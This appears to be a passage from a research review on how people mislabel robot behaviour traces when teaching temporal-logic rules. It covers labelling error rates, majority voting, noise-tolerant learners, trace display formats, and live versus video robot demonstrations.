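The differences in accuracy are not significant, although people who built trajectories spent about twice as long. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but not a large one. These figures leave out eight participants who had stopped trying.

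The trajectories people drew help to explain the lack of improvement. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the specification they were supposed to obey. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored part of the formula, and a few were too short to mean anything. Drawing trajectories correctly didn't guarantee a right answer either. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed it. It is often easy to find three trajectories that obey a specification and win, even when another obeys it and loses.

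The overall score of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 45%, because people chose between two answers in the later study and three in the earlier one. Guessing would score 50% with two answers and 33% with three, so people beat chance by 15 points in the later study and 12 in the earlier one. The specifications also differed in length, with 43 to 97 symbols in the later study and 17 to 49 in the earlier one.

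### What carries over to labelling

These percentages are poor estimates of how often people mislabel traces for a learner. Someone who gives a membership label judges a single trace, so the 45% and 65% are too pessimistic. The Brown rates are closer, but they include notation errors and don't account for people who haven't made up their minds.

The hard cases probably do carry over to a robot's user, as questions about what the user wants. A learner that shows a trace with no delivery is asking whether the delivery was compulsory. A trace that stops just after a pickup breaks the pickup-and-delivery rule, but the user may think the robot hasn't got round to the delivery yet. The symposium attendees could look up a definition to settle such cases, but the robot's user has to decide for themselves.

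People also misread the example itself, whatever they compare it with. In the 2021 student survey, which printed the traces as sets of letters, 13 responses showed clear confusion about the layout. Barnaby and colleagues saw similar problems even when students had no formulas or other notation to misread. Their timed students read a short description of what a program should do and gave the correct output 64.1% of the time overall, and 57.8% in image search, where they overlooked or misidentified objects. When the students instead chose among descriptions of the program's behaviour, they got 88.5% right. Supplying an output leaves more room for error than answering yes or no, so people should be more than 64% accurate when labelling.

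The evidence for a general bias towards yes is weaker. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the Brown answers and found that people had more trouble with traces that broke the formula than with traces that satisfied it. But almost half of the errors came from misreading "until", which leads people to accept traces they should reject, so the apparent bias may come largely from which formulas the survey happened to include. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. A designer who uses accept-or-reject questions should check for the bias in the system at hand rather than assume it.

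The findings on confidence are more consistent. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A learner that asks people how sure they are and gives more weight to confident labels may gain very little.

The validation experiments are most relevant to the end of a session, when a designer might ask the user to approve the learned formula. Members of the public can't reliably check a formula, even when it is written in English, so a user's approval is weak evidence that the labels were correct.

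### What one wrong label does

In the pickup-and-delivery run, the right answer to *pickup, pickup, deliver* is no. If the person sees the delivery at the end, assumes it covered both objects, and says yes, the learner immediately deletes the true rule. It can't recover the rule even if the person answers every later question correctly.

Roy and Huang prove that any formula their learner returns agrees with every label it received. If one label is wrong, any returned formula must also be wrong, because the formula agrees with that label and the true rule does not. If no formula within the size limit fits all the labels, the learner reports a failure, which is better because the person at least finds out that something went wrong.

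A wrong label on one trace will probably affect others, because short formulas can rarely make an exception for a single sequence of events. A formula that accepts *pickup, pickup, deliver* will probably accept other traces with several pickups before a delivery, which the user wanted to forbid.

If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then n answers are all correct with probability (1 − e)^n. For 16 labels and an error rate of 5%, an assumed value within the range the Brown surveys found, this is 0.95^16, or 44%. It would fall to 19% at an error rate of 10%, to about 12% at the logic students' rate of 12%, and to under 1% at the 27% rate of the students who had only read a textbook.

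People are less likely to label every trace correctly if the same average error rate is spread unevenly across the traces. Suppose 15 of the 16 traces are easy, with a 2% error rate, and the last is an awkward case that people get wrong half the time. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a fully correct set falls from 44% to 37%.

The final check on random traces doesn't solve this problem, because the person labels those traces too, and a single wrong label makes a correct formula fail. With 60 labels and a 5% error rate, a correct formula passes only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). At a 1% error rate, it passes 55% of the time. A failed check would usually mean that the person had mislabelled a trace, and the learner cannot distinguish this from a fault in the formula.

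### Asking again

An obvious remedy is to ask about each trace three times and take the majority. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

For e = 5%, this is 0.725%, and the chance that all 16 majority labels are correct rises to 89%.

| Error rate per answer | All 16 labels right, asked once | All 16 right, majority of three |
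|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 98% |
| 5% | 44% | 89% |
| 10% | 19% | 63% |
| 20% | 3% | 17% |

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the number of answers from 16 to 48. At 25 seconds per answer, the time rises from 7 minutes to 20. Much of the extra work is unnecessary because the third answer matters only when the first two disagree. If the learner asks a third time only in those cases, it gets the same majority labels from about 34 answers on average, or 14 minutes.

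All of this assumes that the three answers are independent, and answers from one person often won't be. The person may remember an earlier answer and repeat it, or may have misunderstood something. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues distinguish mistakes, such as slips of the hand, from misconceptions, where the person has the wrong idea. Asking again corrects slips but not misconceptions. In the follow-up, 24 wrong formulas for "red is on exactly once" came from only 14 people, because the respondents who answered the question in both LTL and LTLf made the same error in each.

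In the uneven example above, voting raises the chance of a perfect set only from 37% to 49%, because each answer about the awkward trace is correct half the time, and so is a majority of three such answers. If the person misreads that trace the same way every time, the chance of a perfect set falls to zero. Asking three different people wouldn't help when the rule is one user's own, since the others don't know what that user wants.

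### Learners that allow for mistakes

The learner can also treat labels as uncertain, for example by accepting a formula that contradicts a few of them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) uses a standard version of this idea, in which the learner looks for the smallest formula that contradicts less than a set share, κ, of the trace labels. With 16 labels, κ must be above 1/16, or 6.25%, to allow for one wrong label. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) notes that labelled samples are often imperfect in practice, partly because traces are misclassified.

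This approach suits large collections of traces better than a short interview, because a learner that asks as few questions as possible needs every label. Suppose only one of 16 labels, the one for *pickup, pickup, deliver*, contradicts G(pickup → F X deliver). A learner that allows for one wrong label would treat this correct label as a mistake and return the formula, because it is shorter than the true rule.

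To be safe against one wrong label, the learner needs at least three labelled traces for each rival rule on which that rival and the true rule disagree. The true rule then contradicts at most one label, and the rival contradicts at least two. This takes roughly as much work as asking about the same trace three times, but the three traces can be different, so a person who misreads one may still read the other two correctly.

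A learner can also look for answers that can't all be true. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method, which uses both labels and preferences, detects circular preferences and cases where a person prefers a trace they rejected to one they accepted. When no candidate fits all the answers, the solver that searches for candidates can return a small set of conflicting answers. The learner can drop them, or show them to the person and ask which one to correct.

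Asking the user requires little effort from them and focuses the question on the problem. Dropping the whole set discards good answers along with the bad one, and the learner has to replace the good ones. In a simulation with one small benchmark rule, the number of questions grew as the error rate rose.

Plain labels give this method less information. Roy and Huang's learner does not need to show a labelled trace again, so the person has no chance to contradict themselves. The learner can detect a wrong label only if no formula within the size limit fits the labels. It may never detect a consistent misunderstanding, because the person's answers fit a valid rule that differs from the one they meant.

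Probabilistic updating avoids the irreversible step because the learner gives every formula a probability and never sets it to zero. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each formula that agrees with the answer by 1 − e, multiplies the others by e, and rescales so that the total is 1.

In the table-setting example, the strict rule (no bowl before the plate) has probability 0.3 and the looser rule 0.7. The user has the looser rule in mind but mistakenly rejects the bowl alone. With e = 5%, the strict rule gets 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and the looser one 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11. The learner now favours the wrong rule, but if it next shows the bowl going down before the plate and the user correctly accepts this, the probabilities return to exactly 0.3 and 0.7. A learner designed for perfect answers would have set the looser rule's probability to zero after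 the first label. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah's table-setting learner already keeps probabilities of this kind, so it would need only a change in how it treats the person's assessments.

In principle, this takes fewer answers than voting. A perfect yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, compared with 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.53 at 10%. Separating 3.9 million formulas takes about 22 perfect answers, so it would take at least 31 or so at 5% and 41 at 10%. Majority voting at 5% would take 66 answers, or 46 if the learner skips the third answer when the first two agree. The figures of 31 and 41 assume an ideal learner that always finds a trace on which the probabilities split evenly. A real learner would need more answers, and it would stop when one rule was probable enough, without ever being certain. It would also have to keep track of millions of formulas, since no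 label eliminates any of them, so the person might wait longer between questions.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the error rate it uses. If people wrongly accept 10% of bad traces but wrongly reject only 2% of good ones, a rejection should shift the odds by a factor of 45 (0.90/0.02) and an acceptance by less than 10 (0.98/0.10). A single rate of 5% would make both factors 19, and the learner would give acceptances too much weight. Repeating a question is even riskier, because three identical answers about the same trace would shift the odds by a factor of 19³, or almost 7,000, even if the person had misread the trace all three times.

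## Showing a trace as animation, still picture or text

A person can label a trace correctly only if they notice the event that decides the answer. If the display hides that event, repeating the question may not help. The learner works with a list of events, such as *pickup, pickup, deliver*. A designer has to present that list in a form people can understand, and every form leaves something out.

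### One trace in five displays

Suppose a mail robot should carry one parcel at a time, as in the pickup-and-delivery rule. The user should then reject a ten-second trace in which the robot takes a parcel from a shelf at second 2, drives off, returns to the same shelf for another at second 6, and makes a delivery at second 10.

| Display | What it shows | What it can hide | Cost to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
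| Played animation | Movement, and what the robot is carrying | Anything the viewer missed or has forgotten | Ten seconds, plus any replays |
| Path on a map | Every place the robot went | The second stop at the shelf, which lands on top of the first | A glance, if the path is simple |
| Row of key frames | Chosen moments, in order | Whatever happened between them | A few seconds |
| Timeline of events | When each event happened, and how often | Places, movement and what the robot is carrying | A few seconds, once the viewer can read it |
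| Sentence | Whatever the writer mentions | Whatever the writer leaves out | A few seconds |

No study seems to have compared these displays on accept-or-reject questions about temporal-logic rules. The table is inferred from what each display contains, and its reading times are guesses. Existing experiments tested preference labelling, video annotation and explanations of how trained software agents behave.

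The order of events is easy to see in a timeline or a row of frames, where position on the screen shows time. A map uses position to show place, so it needs arrows or numbers to show time, and these become hard to follow where the path crosses itself. A sentence can give events in the order they happened, but it can also mention a later event first, as in "the robot made a delivery after two pickups".

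A repeated event is easy to miss when both occurrences look alike. On the map, both pickups fall on one dot, and their key frames are nearly identical. Someone watching the animation has to remember the first pickup for four seconds to recognise the second as a repeat. The timeline shows the repetition most clearly, as two marks in the same row.

An event that never happens is the hardest to show because there is nothing to draw. If the robot never delivers, the animation ends, and the viewer may think the recording stopped too soon. A key frame can't show a missing delivery because there is no moment to capture. A timeline can show it as an empty row, but only if the designer includes a row for deliveries even when none happen. The learner can choose the rows based on the events in its candidate specifications. A map works well for showing that the robot never entered a room. A sentence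 such as "The robot made no delivery" makes the absence explicit, but it also hints to the reader that deliveries matter.

### Adding key frames to video

*FARPLS*, the fullest test of an improved display, studies people's preferences between videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The researchers first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos and interviewed them. The participants had trouble deciding what mattered, overlooked details and lost concentration. One did not notice the can bumping the table.

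The interface the researchers then built addresses all three problems. It shows two videos side by side, which the person can play together or separately. Buttons underneath mark collisions, the pickup, the release, the can's highest point and its closest approach to the table's edge. Hovering over a button shows a still picture of that moment, and clicking the button loops that part of the video. Charts show the feature, such as path length, in which each movement is most unusual compared with the rest of the dataset.

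The interface also changes the order of the questions and gives feedback. Early pairs cover a wide range of behaviour so that people can work out their criteria. About every ten pairs, the program repeats an earlier one. If the person gives the same answer, a message praises their care. If not, it suggests a break.

Half of the 42 participants used this interface, and the other half used a plain one with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labelled 115 pairs, 10 of which were repeats.

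| Measure | Plain interface | Added aids | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Mental challenge (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| "I may overlook important details" (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |
| Enough support to identify features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 | Yes |
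| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

On average, people with the added aids answered one more of the ten repeated pairs consistently, but took 39% longer, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. The gain seems worth the extra time, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the key frames, because the display, the order of pairs and the feedback all changed together. The feedback is particularly worrying because only one group received messages about their consistency, and these may have prompted people to remember their answers.

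More consistent answers may not be better, because the charts highlight whatever is statistically unusual, which may be unrelated to what the person wants.

The result on overlooked details mainly shows that people can't judge how much they have missed. Both groups rated themselves near the middle of the scale. But when interviewers went through a list of 11 features with the 21 people who had used the plain interface, 18 had not considered power use, 14 contact force, and 8 the can's orientation. Power use and contact force are not visible in a video. The other group reported noticing all 11 features, which is unsurprising because their interface displayed them.

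Buttons of this kind would make repetition easy to see in traces for temporal logic. The mail robot's trace would have two pickup buttons and one delivery button. A missing delivery would have no button, so the designer would need to add one labelled "no delivery". *FARPLS* can't show whether people would notice a missing delivery without that button, because every movement in the study ended with the can successfully placed.

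Extra information also slowed people down in *ATLAS* (2026), a study of a tool for marking where each action in a robot recording begins and ends. Annotators took 7.5 seconds longer per action when they saw plots of the robot's sensor readings alongside the video, but the plots clearly improved the quality of their work. The researchers suspect that the plots increased mental load, though they did not test this. In both studies, the measured drawback of a richer display was the extra time it took. If a learner asks only 16 questions, an extra five seconds on each adds 80 seconds in total.

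### What animation draws attention to

An animation shows how smoothly a robot moves, even when the rule is only about which events happen. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of animated movements. The interface showed each movement's task score above it, as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

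A user may reject an animated trace because the arm wobbled, even if the trace follows the rules. That reaction is useful when the aim is to learn the user's tastes, but it gives a learner of temporal-logic rules a wrong label. A timeline would hide the wobble, along with any movement problem the user did want to forbid, so it suits rules about events better than rules about motion.

The viewpoint may also change people's answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people pairs of simulated robot journeys past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in a virtual-reality headset, in a video from above, and in a video from the standing person's position. Their answers for any two displays matched only 67% to 69% of the time.

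It is unclear how much of the other 30% or so was due to the displays, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same display. If people had a fixed preference for each pair but pressed the wrong button 19% of the time, whatever the display, two answers would agree with probability 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%. The plain-interface group in *FARPLS* changed 21% of their answers with no change of display. The two tasks were different, but this suggests that much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

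When people's answers differed between the two displays, they tended to choose shorter and straighter paths on the screen, and paths that stayed further from the standing person in the headset. de Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but they trained a simulated robot on the answers from each display. The one trained on headset answers kept 1.33 metres from the person at its closest, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on the screen's view from above. The choice of view could therefore change a rule such as "stay at least a metre from people", but it probably would not change one about the order of deliveries.

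Participants felt more confident when wearing the headset, and about four in five ranked it the most useful display. The study had no right answers to check their judgements against, so it can't show whether they judged any better.

### Layout and playback speed

de Heuvel and colleagues played the two journeys one after the other and allowed no replays, while *FARPLS* put the videos side by side and allowed as many as people wanted. Neither study varied the layout, so it isn't clear which is better. Watching in sequence means remembering the first trace during the second. Watching side by side means dividing attention between two robots, which is harder if their pickups happen at different moments. This matters only for preference queries.

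None of these studies varied playback speed either. Playing a 26-step trace at four steps per second instead of one would cut the viewing time to 6.5 seconds, but a pickup that lasts one step would be on screen for only a quarter of a second. A designer could instead speed up only the steps in which the robot is just travelling. If four of the 26 steps contain events, playing those at one step per second and the rest at four steps per second takes 9.5 seconds.

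Another way to reduce viewing time per label is to ask several questions about each video. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watched two videos side by side and compared them on several criteria they chose themselves. Each label took less time than when people gave only one per viewing, because the viewing time was spread across several labels.

### Charts instead of animation

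Some direct evidence for still pictures comes from *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), which aims to explain how teams of trained robots behave. Its chart has a row for each robot and a column for each moment when the team completes a task. In one example, eight steps of a rescue mission become three columns: two robots rescue a victim, two remove an obstacle, and one fights a fire. The user study compared this chart with an animation and also tested written explanations. The researchers report that their explanations significantly improved people's satisfaction and their answers to questions about the robots.

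The chart probably helps because it shows only completed tasks. This suits a question about the order of tasks, but it would hide an abandoned attempt or a forbidden detour. The chart also shows the team's most likely behaviour, while a learner asks about one specific trace, often an unusual one.

People don't always recognise which display helps them. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new summary of how robots coordinate with a separate flowchart for each robot. People answered more questions correctly with the new summary but rated it only somewhat higher, so asking only which display they liked would have missed most of the benefit. The researchers suggest that the preference was limited because people were used to flowcharts.

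Several tools draw timelines or diagrams for temporal logic, but they draw the rule and not the trace. *Visualization of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Scott-Brown and Papachristodoulou, 2017) links a formula, a text version and a diagram, alongside an example trajectory that satisfies the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends a tool that turns formulas into timelines, so that developers who don't know the logic can check what a language model has written. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of format when people judged whole specifications, so pictures of formulas may not improve people's judgement. That result doesn't settle whether a timeline of one trace would help.

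### Sentences, and what they leave out

Studies differ on whether people prefer text or pictures. All ten participants in *Why?* (2021) preferred visual explanations of an agent's behaviour to written ones, and three said the text took more mental effort. But participants in a larger study, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), preferred written summaries to video clips, and they were at least as good at identifying the agent from the text as from the video.

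The quality of the writing may explain the difference. Participants in *Why?* complained that the text was wordy and hard to understand, while Admoni and colleagues used summaries from a language model told to be concise. Both studies explained an agent's general behaviour. A summary of many journeys can save people a lot of watching, but a summary of a single ten-second trace would save less.

Admoni and colleagues produce their text in two stages, which carry different risks for a learner's questions. A simple program first turns every observation and action into words, such as "turn left". The resulting text is tedious to read but includes everything the program can describe. A language model then condenses 50 runs into a short summary. It writes ten versions, and the method picks the fifth closest to their average, because versions near the average are too general and those far from it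 are too specific.

Condensing of this kind removes rare events, which is reasonable when the reader wants to know what an agent usually does. It is unsuitable for a distinguishing trace, where the unusual event is often the whole reason for asking. "The robot picked up parcels and delivered them" is true of the mail robot's trace, but also of *pickup, deliver, pickup, deliver*, which the user should accept. A user who reads only that sentence cannot label both traces correctly.

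A description is therefore safe only if every trace that fits it deserves the same label. For short traces, the simplest safeguard is a fixed template that lists every event in order: "The robot picked up a parcel, picked up another parcel, then made a delivery." For long traces, the template could skip steps in which no event in the candidate specifications happens or changes, and list any of those events that never happen.

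Text can also add details that the event names don't give. "The robot delivered both parcels" reads naturally, but the event names don't show whether the robot delivered both. A reader who would accept two parcels in one trip might then accept a trace in which the robot left one behind.

Generated text may mention the right event but describe it wrongly. Admoni and colleagues warn that language models can invent details, although six experts' summaries largely agreed with the generated ones. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and newer ones probably invent less, but errors remain in more recent work. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), people checked generated descriptions of a two-armed robot against video. They accepted 90.5% of the divisions between actions but only 78.7% of the labels for what a moving arm was doing. Reviewers with annotation experience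 accepted fewer than those without.

Those reviewers could see the video, but a user who sees only the text cannot catch such a mistake and will, in good faith, label a trace that never happened. Showing the text beside an animation or a timeline would let users check it, but would also give them more to look at.

### Marking the status of a rule at each step

A display can also show what a rule requires at each moment. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, introduce a method for this called Rule Status Assessment. It takes a finished trace and a known LTL rule, and gives the rule one of four statuses at each step, counting from a chosen starting point:

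- **Active**: the trace keeps the rule, any condition that triggers the rule holds, and the steps from here on still matter to the result.
- **Satisfied**: this is the last active step.
- **Inactive**: the trace keeps the rule, but nothing is at stake, because the robot has already done what was required or nothing triggered the rule.
- **Violated**: the trace from the starting point breaks the rule.

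In the main example, a robot crosses a muddy yard in 12 steps, numbered 0 to 11. It gets muddy at step 2, wipes itself on a mat at step 5, reaches the door at step 8 and washes at step 11. One rule is that whenever the robot is muddy, it must not go inside until it has wiped itself. The whole rule begins with "always", so it is active at every step, which gives the viewer little information. The part about staying outside is more useful because, counting from step 2, it is active only until the robot wipes itself at step 5, the period when the robot had to stay out.

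Other results are harder to understand. The method labels the rule "if the robot ever goes inside, it must eventually wash" as active and satisfied at step 0 and inactive from then on, although the robot doesn't wash until step 11. This is because the method evaluates the finished trace, so the result at step 0 already takes into account that the robot will go inside and wash. Brindise and Langbort admit that this output is "less intuitive" and suggest looking at the parts of the rule separately.

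The mail robot's trace shows a similar problem. The full rule is marked as violated at every step because a broken rule has that status throughout. When the inner part of the rule is checked from each event in turn, it is violated at the first pickup, satisfied at the second and inactive at the delivery. The method places the fault at the first pickup because no delivery comes between it and the next pickup. Most people would say the mistake was the second pickup, so colouring the first one red could confuse them more than using no colour.

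The method looks most useful for long traces with many events. Brindise and Langbort give a driving example with 21 rules, 54 possible labels and trips of 90 steps, so a full timeline of one trip would have 4,860 cells. When they ask why the car slowed and changed lanes, the method picks out a few relevant rules, such as one about reducing speed in a construction zone. They did not test whether people understand traces better with the method.

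A more basic obstacle to showing a rule's status while a learner is still asking questions is that nobody has written the rule down yet. The learner could show the status of a candidate specification. But a distinguishing trace violates one candidate and not another, so showing only one status would suggest an answer to the user, and showing both would turn the question into a choice between two rules. It seems safer to show a status only after the person has labelled the trace. They could then see what their label implies and correct it if they had misread the trace, though they would have to look at some traces twice.

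## Watching a physical robot perform the trace

A person watching a real robot perform a trace sees it once, at the robot's pace, along with anything that goes wrong, whereas a viewer can replay or skip a trace on a screen. The table-setting experiment of Shah, Wadhwania and Shah is the main evidence on this, because real people answered a physical robot's questions about LTL rules.

### How the robot picks what to perform

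The robot considers only rules built from three kinds of clause: what must never happen, what must happen eventually, and what must happen in a certain order. It holds a probability for each rule and updates it after every demonstration or answer. When a demonstration fits two rules, each extra clause in a rule doubles the weight the demonstration gives that rule. The strict rule from the earlier example (no fork, a bowl eventually, no bowl before the plate) has three clauses and the looser one has two. If the robot starts with no preference between them, two demonstrations of plate then bowl bring the strict rule to 80%, and five bring it to 97%.

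To choose a question, the robot scores each way the task could end. It adds the probabilities of the rules the performance would satisfy and subtracts those of the rules it would break. A score of 1 means the ending is certainly acceptable, −1 means it is certainly unacceptable, and 0 means the chances are even. In the earlier example, with the strict rule at 0.3 and the looser one at 0.7, the bowl alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is closer to 0 than any other ending's score, so the robot plans a series of actions that leads to it. The score doesn't account for how long the performance will take or how hard it will be to judge.

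The model assumes error-free assessments, but when a rule conflicts with an answer, it multiplies the rule's weight by a very small constant instead of deleting the rule. If the constant is 0.001, a mistaken rejection of the bowl alone raises the probability of the strict rule from 30% to 99.8%, compared with 89% for a learner that expects 5% of answers to be wrong. The robot then treats the bowl alone as almost certainly unacceptable, so it has little reason to ask about it again.

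### The sessions and the result

Each run began with a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife on one table, and the robot or the participant moved them to another. The first task required moving all five, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order and the cutlery at any point, so 20 of the 120 possible orders were correct. The participant gave two demonstrations, the robot asked about three performances of its own, and then it performed the task three more times to show what it had learned.

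Eighteen people came to the laboratory, but hardware failures ended three sessions, leaving 15 participants. After the COVID-19 pandemic stopped in-person work, 12 more people took part by video call and gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely. This phase added a second task, in which the plate and bowl were required in that order, the cutlery was optional and the small plate was forbidden.

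Shah, Wadhwania and Shah measured success by dividing the number of clauses a rule shares with the true rule by the number that appear in either, then averaging over the robot's probabilities. In the first version of the paper, the average similarity was 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.92. The final version repeats that figure in its introduction, but its results section gives a median of 0.83, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.94.

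The similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.83 measure how much the clauses of the learned rule overlap with those of the true rule, not how often the robot sets the table correctly. If the true rule has six clauses and the robot learns all six plus one that the person never wanted, the similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. The robot would still set the table acceptably, but it would avoid some arrangements for no reason.

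The questions did not beat plain demonstrations on this task. In the first version of the study, training with five demonstrations and no questions reached 0.93 (0.88 to 0.98). One participant described varying the order to show the robot which parts of it mattered. The simulated teacher in the paper's other experiments instead generated each demonstration independently. Questions did better in those simulations, which covered many different rules, so the result may be specific to this task. People who plan their demonstrations may also leave the robot less to ask about.

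The only usability data are ratings of how correct and how flexible the trained robot seemed, and these did not differ significantly between training methods. In open comments, one participant wanted a confidence score with each query, and another could not understand why the robot took longer at some points than at others.

### Do people judge a recording as they would the real robot?

Comparing the laboratory and remote phases can't isolate the effect of watching a physical robot, because the tasks and the method of demonstration also changed. No study seems to have compared people's accept-or-reject labels for a temporal rule when they watch the same traces live and on video. The closest experiments measure what people think of a robot's manners.

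For *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) filmed a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. The versions ranged from the robot waiting silently to the robot looking at the person, asking for help and looking at the door. Online participants watched first-person videos of all the versions. Other people then met the robot at the same door, with 13 people seeing each of two versions.

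| Measure | Video (385 people) | Live (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence of the silent robot (1–5) | 3.15 | 3.43 |
| Social intelligence of the robot that looks and asks (1–5) | 3.83 | 3.95 |
| Help for the silent robot | 3.37 out of 5 | 1 of 13 opened the door |
| Help for the robot that looks and asks | 4.38 out of 5 | 11 of 13 opened the door |

The ranking was the same in both settings, but the level of help may not have been. The online help score measures how far people agreed that the person in the video had acted as they would have. The silent robot scored above the midpoint online, yet almost nobody helped it in real life. The two measures are different and the live group was much younger, so this only hints at a difference in leniency. Such a difference matters for membership labels because someone slightly more lenient towards a video may accept a trace they would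 reject in their own kitchen, even if they would rank any two traces the same way in both settings.

On average, studies find small differences between real and virtual robots. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, gathered 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant effect on how human the robot seemed (average correlation −0.01), how socially present it felt (−0.12) or how engaged people were (−0.19).

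This does not show that the two are equivalent. Each average comes from only 9 to 11 studies, the intervals for presence and engagement extend to about −0.4, and the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. The accuracy of a label is an objective measure, and an earlier meta-analysis that Esterwood and colleagues discuss found an advantage for physical robots on objective measures, though not on self-reports.

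The results for particular tasks are also mixed. *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, a pilot study, had a robot fetch an object and approach people from different directions. People's preferences in the live and video versions agreed to a moderate or high degree, but the paper warns against replacing live trials with video. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), how researchers described a robot and how it behaved changed how much of a mind people saw in it, but only in virtual settings. One of the paper's online video surveys also shows the risk of having no experimenter present, since 170 of the 232 people who finished it failed an attention check.

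Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, used recordings to ask ten adults with paralysis about a kitchen robot's speed, distance and notifications. They justify using video by saying that it gets similar feedback to a live robot when the task is relatively simple. That seems reasonable for notifications but less certain for distance, because a robot on video can't bump the viewer. Similarly, Hindi (2026), in *Do robots need bodies?*, reports that researchers at the University of Michigan expect physical presence to matter more for handovers, movement through shared space and physical risk than for speech and general social impressions, though one of them says that nobody really knows yet.

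Virtual reality may be a good substitute for a physical robot where distance matters. In *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people perceived a robot's navigation around them similarly in a headset and in the real world. In de Heuvel and colleagues' study, headset users' answers produced a robot that kept further from people. If the 2026 finding holds generally, those answers were probably closer to the ones they would have given about a real robot.

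For a rule about the order of events, such as plate before bowl, viewers would probably give the same labels after watching a clear video as after watching the robot live. They need to recognise the objects and remember the sequence, and they can do both without being in the room. This is an inference from what the rule requires, and a simple experiment could test it.

### The time and risk of a real performance

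If the robot takes 20 seconds to move each of five objects and someone then spends 30 seconds putting them all back, one question about a full table takes 130 seconds before the person answers. Sixteen such questions would take 35 minutes, compared with 7 minutes at the 25 seconds per label assumed earlier for short traces. Adding the 60-label final check would bring the session to 2 hours and 45 minutes. The table-setting study avoided this by asking only three questions, which was possible partly because its rules had a fixed form.

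Letting people reject a run early would save some time. If the robot placed the five objects in a random order and got it wrong, the error would be visible after 1.8 objects on average. The person could stop the robot there, which would also leave fewer objects to put back. An acceptable run would still have to continue to the end.

The person also can't replay a live performance. If they look away as the bowl goes down, the robot has to reset the scene and repeat the run, and the second attempt may not match the first. Hauser and colleagues had a hidden researcher steer the robot to match the video, but the place and timing of its behaviour still varied slightly. People also walked at different speeds, and some heard the request but missed the look that went with it.

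Safety limits which questions a robot can ask by physically performing a trace. The most informative trace is one the robot estimates has a nearly even chance of being unacceptable, so it expects to break the rule about half the time. This is harmless if the mistake is leaving out a plate. But to ask whether it may carry a hot pan past a child, the robot would have to do it. Restricting the robot to physically possible traces does not help, because dangerous traces are possible too. For rules about injury, breakage or anything else that can't be undone, a simulation is the only sensible way to show the trace.

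### When the robot makes a mistake

Faults can end a session, as they did for three of the 18 people in the laboratory, but the experimenter at least knows when this happens. A fault that goes unnoticed, or that the person mistakes for part of the question, can lead to a wrong label.

Suppose the robot tests whether the plate has to come first by placing only the bowl, but lets the bowl fall the last few centimetres. The user doesn't care about the order but reasonably says no because of the drop. The trace records only which objects were successfully placed, so the learner treats the answer as a rejection of "bowl without plate" and wrongly infers that the order matters.

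A fault causes a different problem when it changes the sequence of events. If the robot tries to place the plate first but fails to grip it, the person sees an attempt in the right order and may accept it. If the sensors correctly record that the plate never reached the table, the learner treats the acceptance as evidence that the plate can be left out. It treats the acceptance as approval of a complete run if the sensors wrongly record success.

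A change in a robot's pace can affect what people think they are seeing. In *Emotional Tandem Robots* (2024), a study of robots whose movements expressed moods, people thought the "sad" robot lagged behind more than the others. The researchers had to exclude a participant when a hardware failure altered the robot's speed. A user answering a robot's questions might similarly read a pause for computation as hesitation, or as a sign that the robot expects the answer to be no.

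Viewers are poor at telling why a robot moved as it did. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries and asked whether a person had been steering the robot. Without any explanation, they were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate what the robots could do. Someone who overestimates a robot's skill may be more likely to mistake a clumsy drop for a deliberate one.

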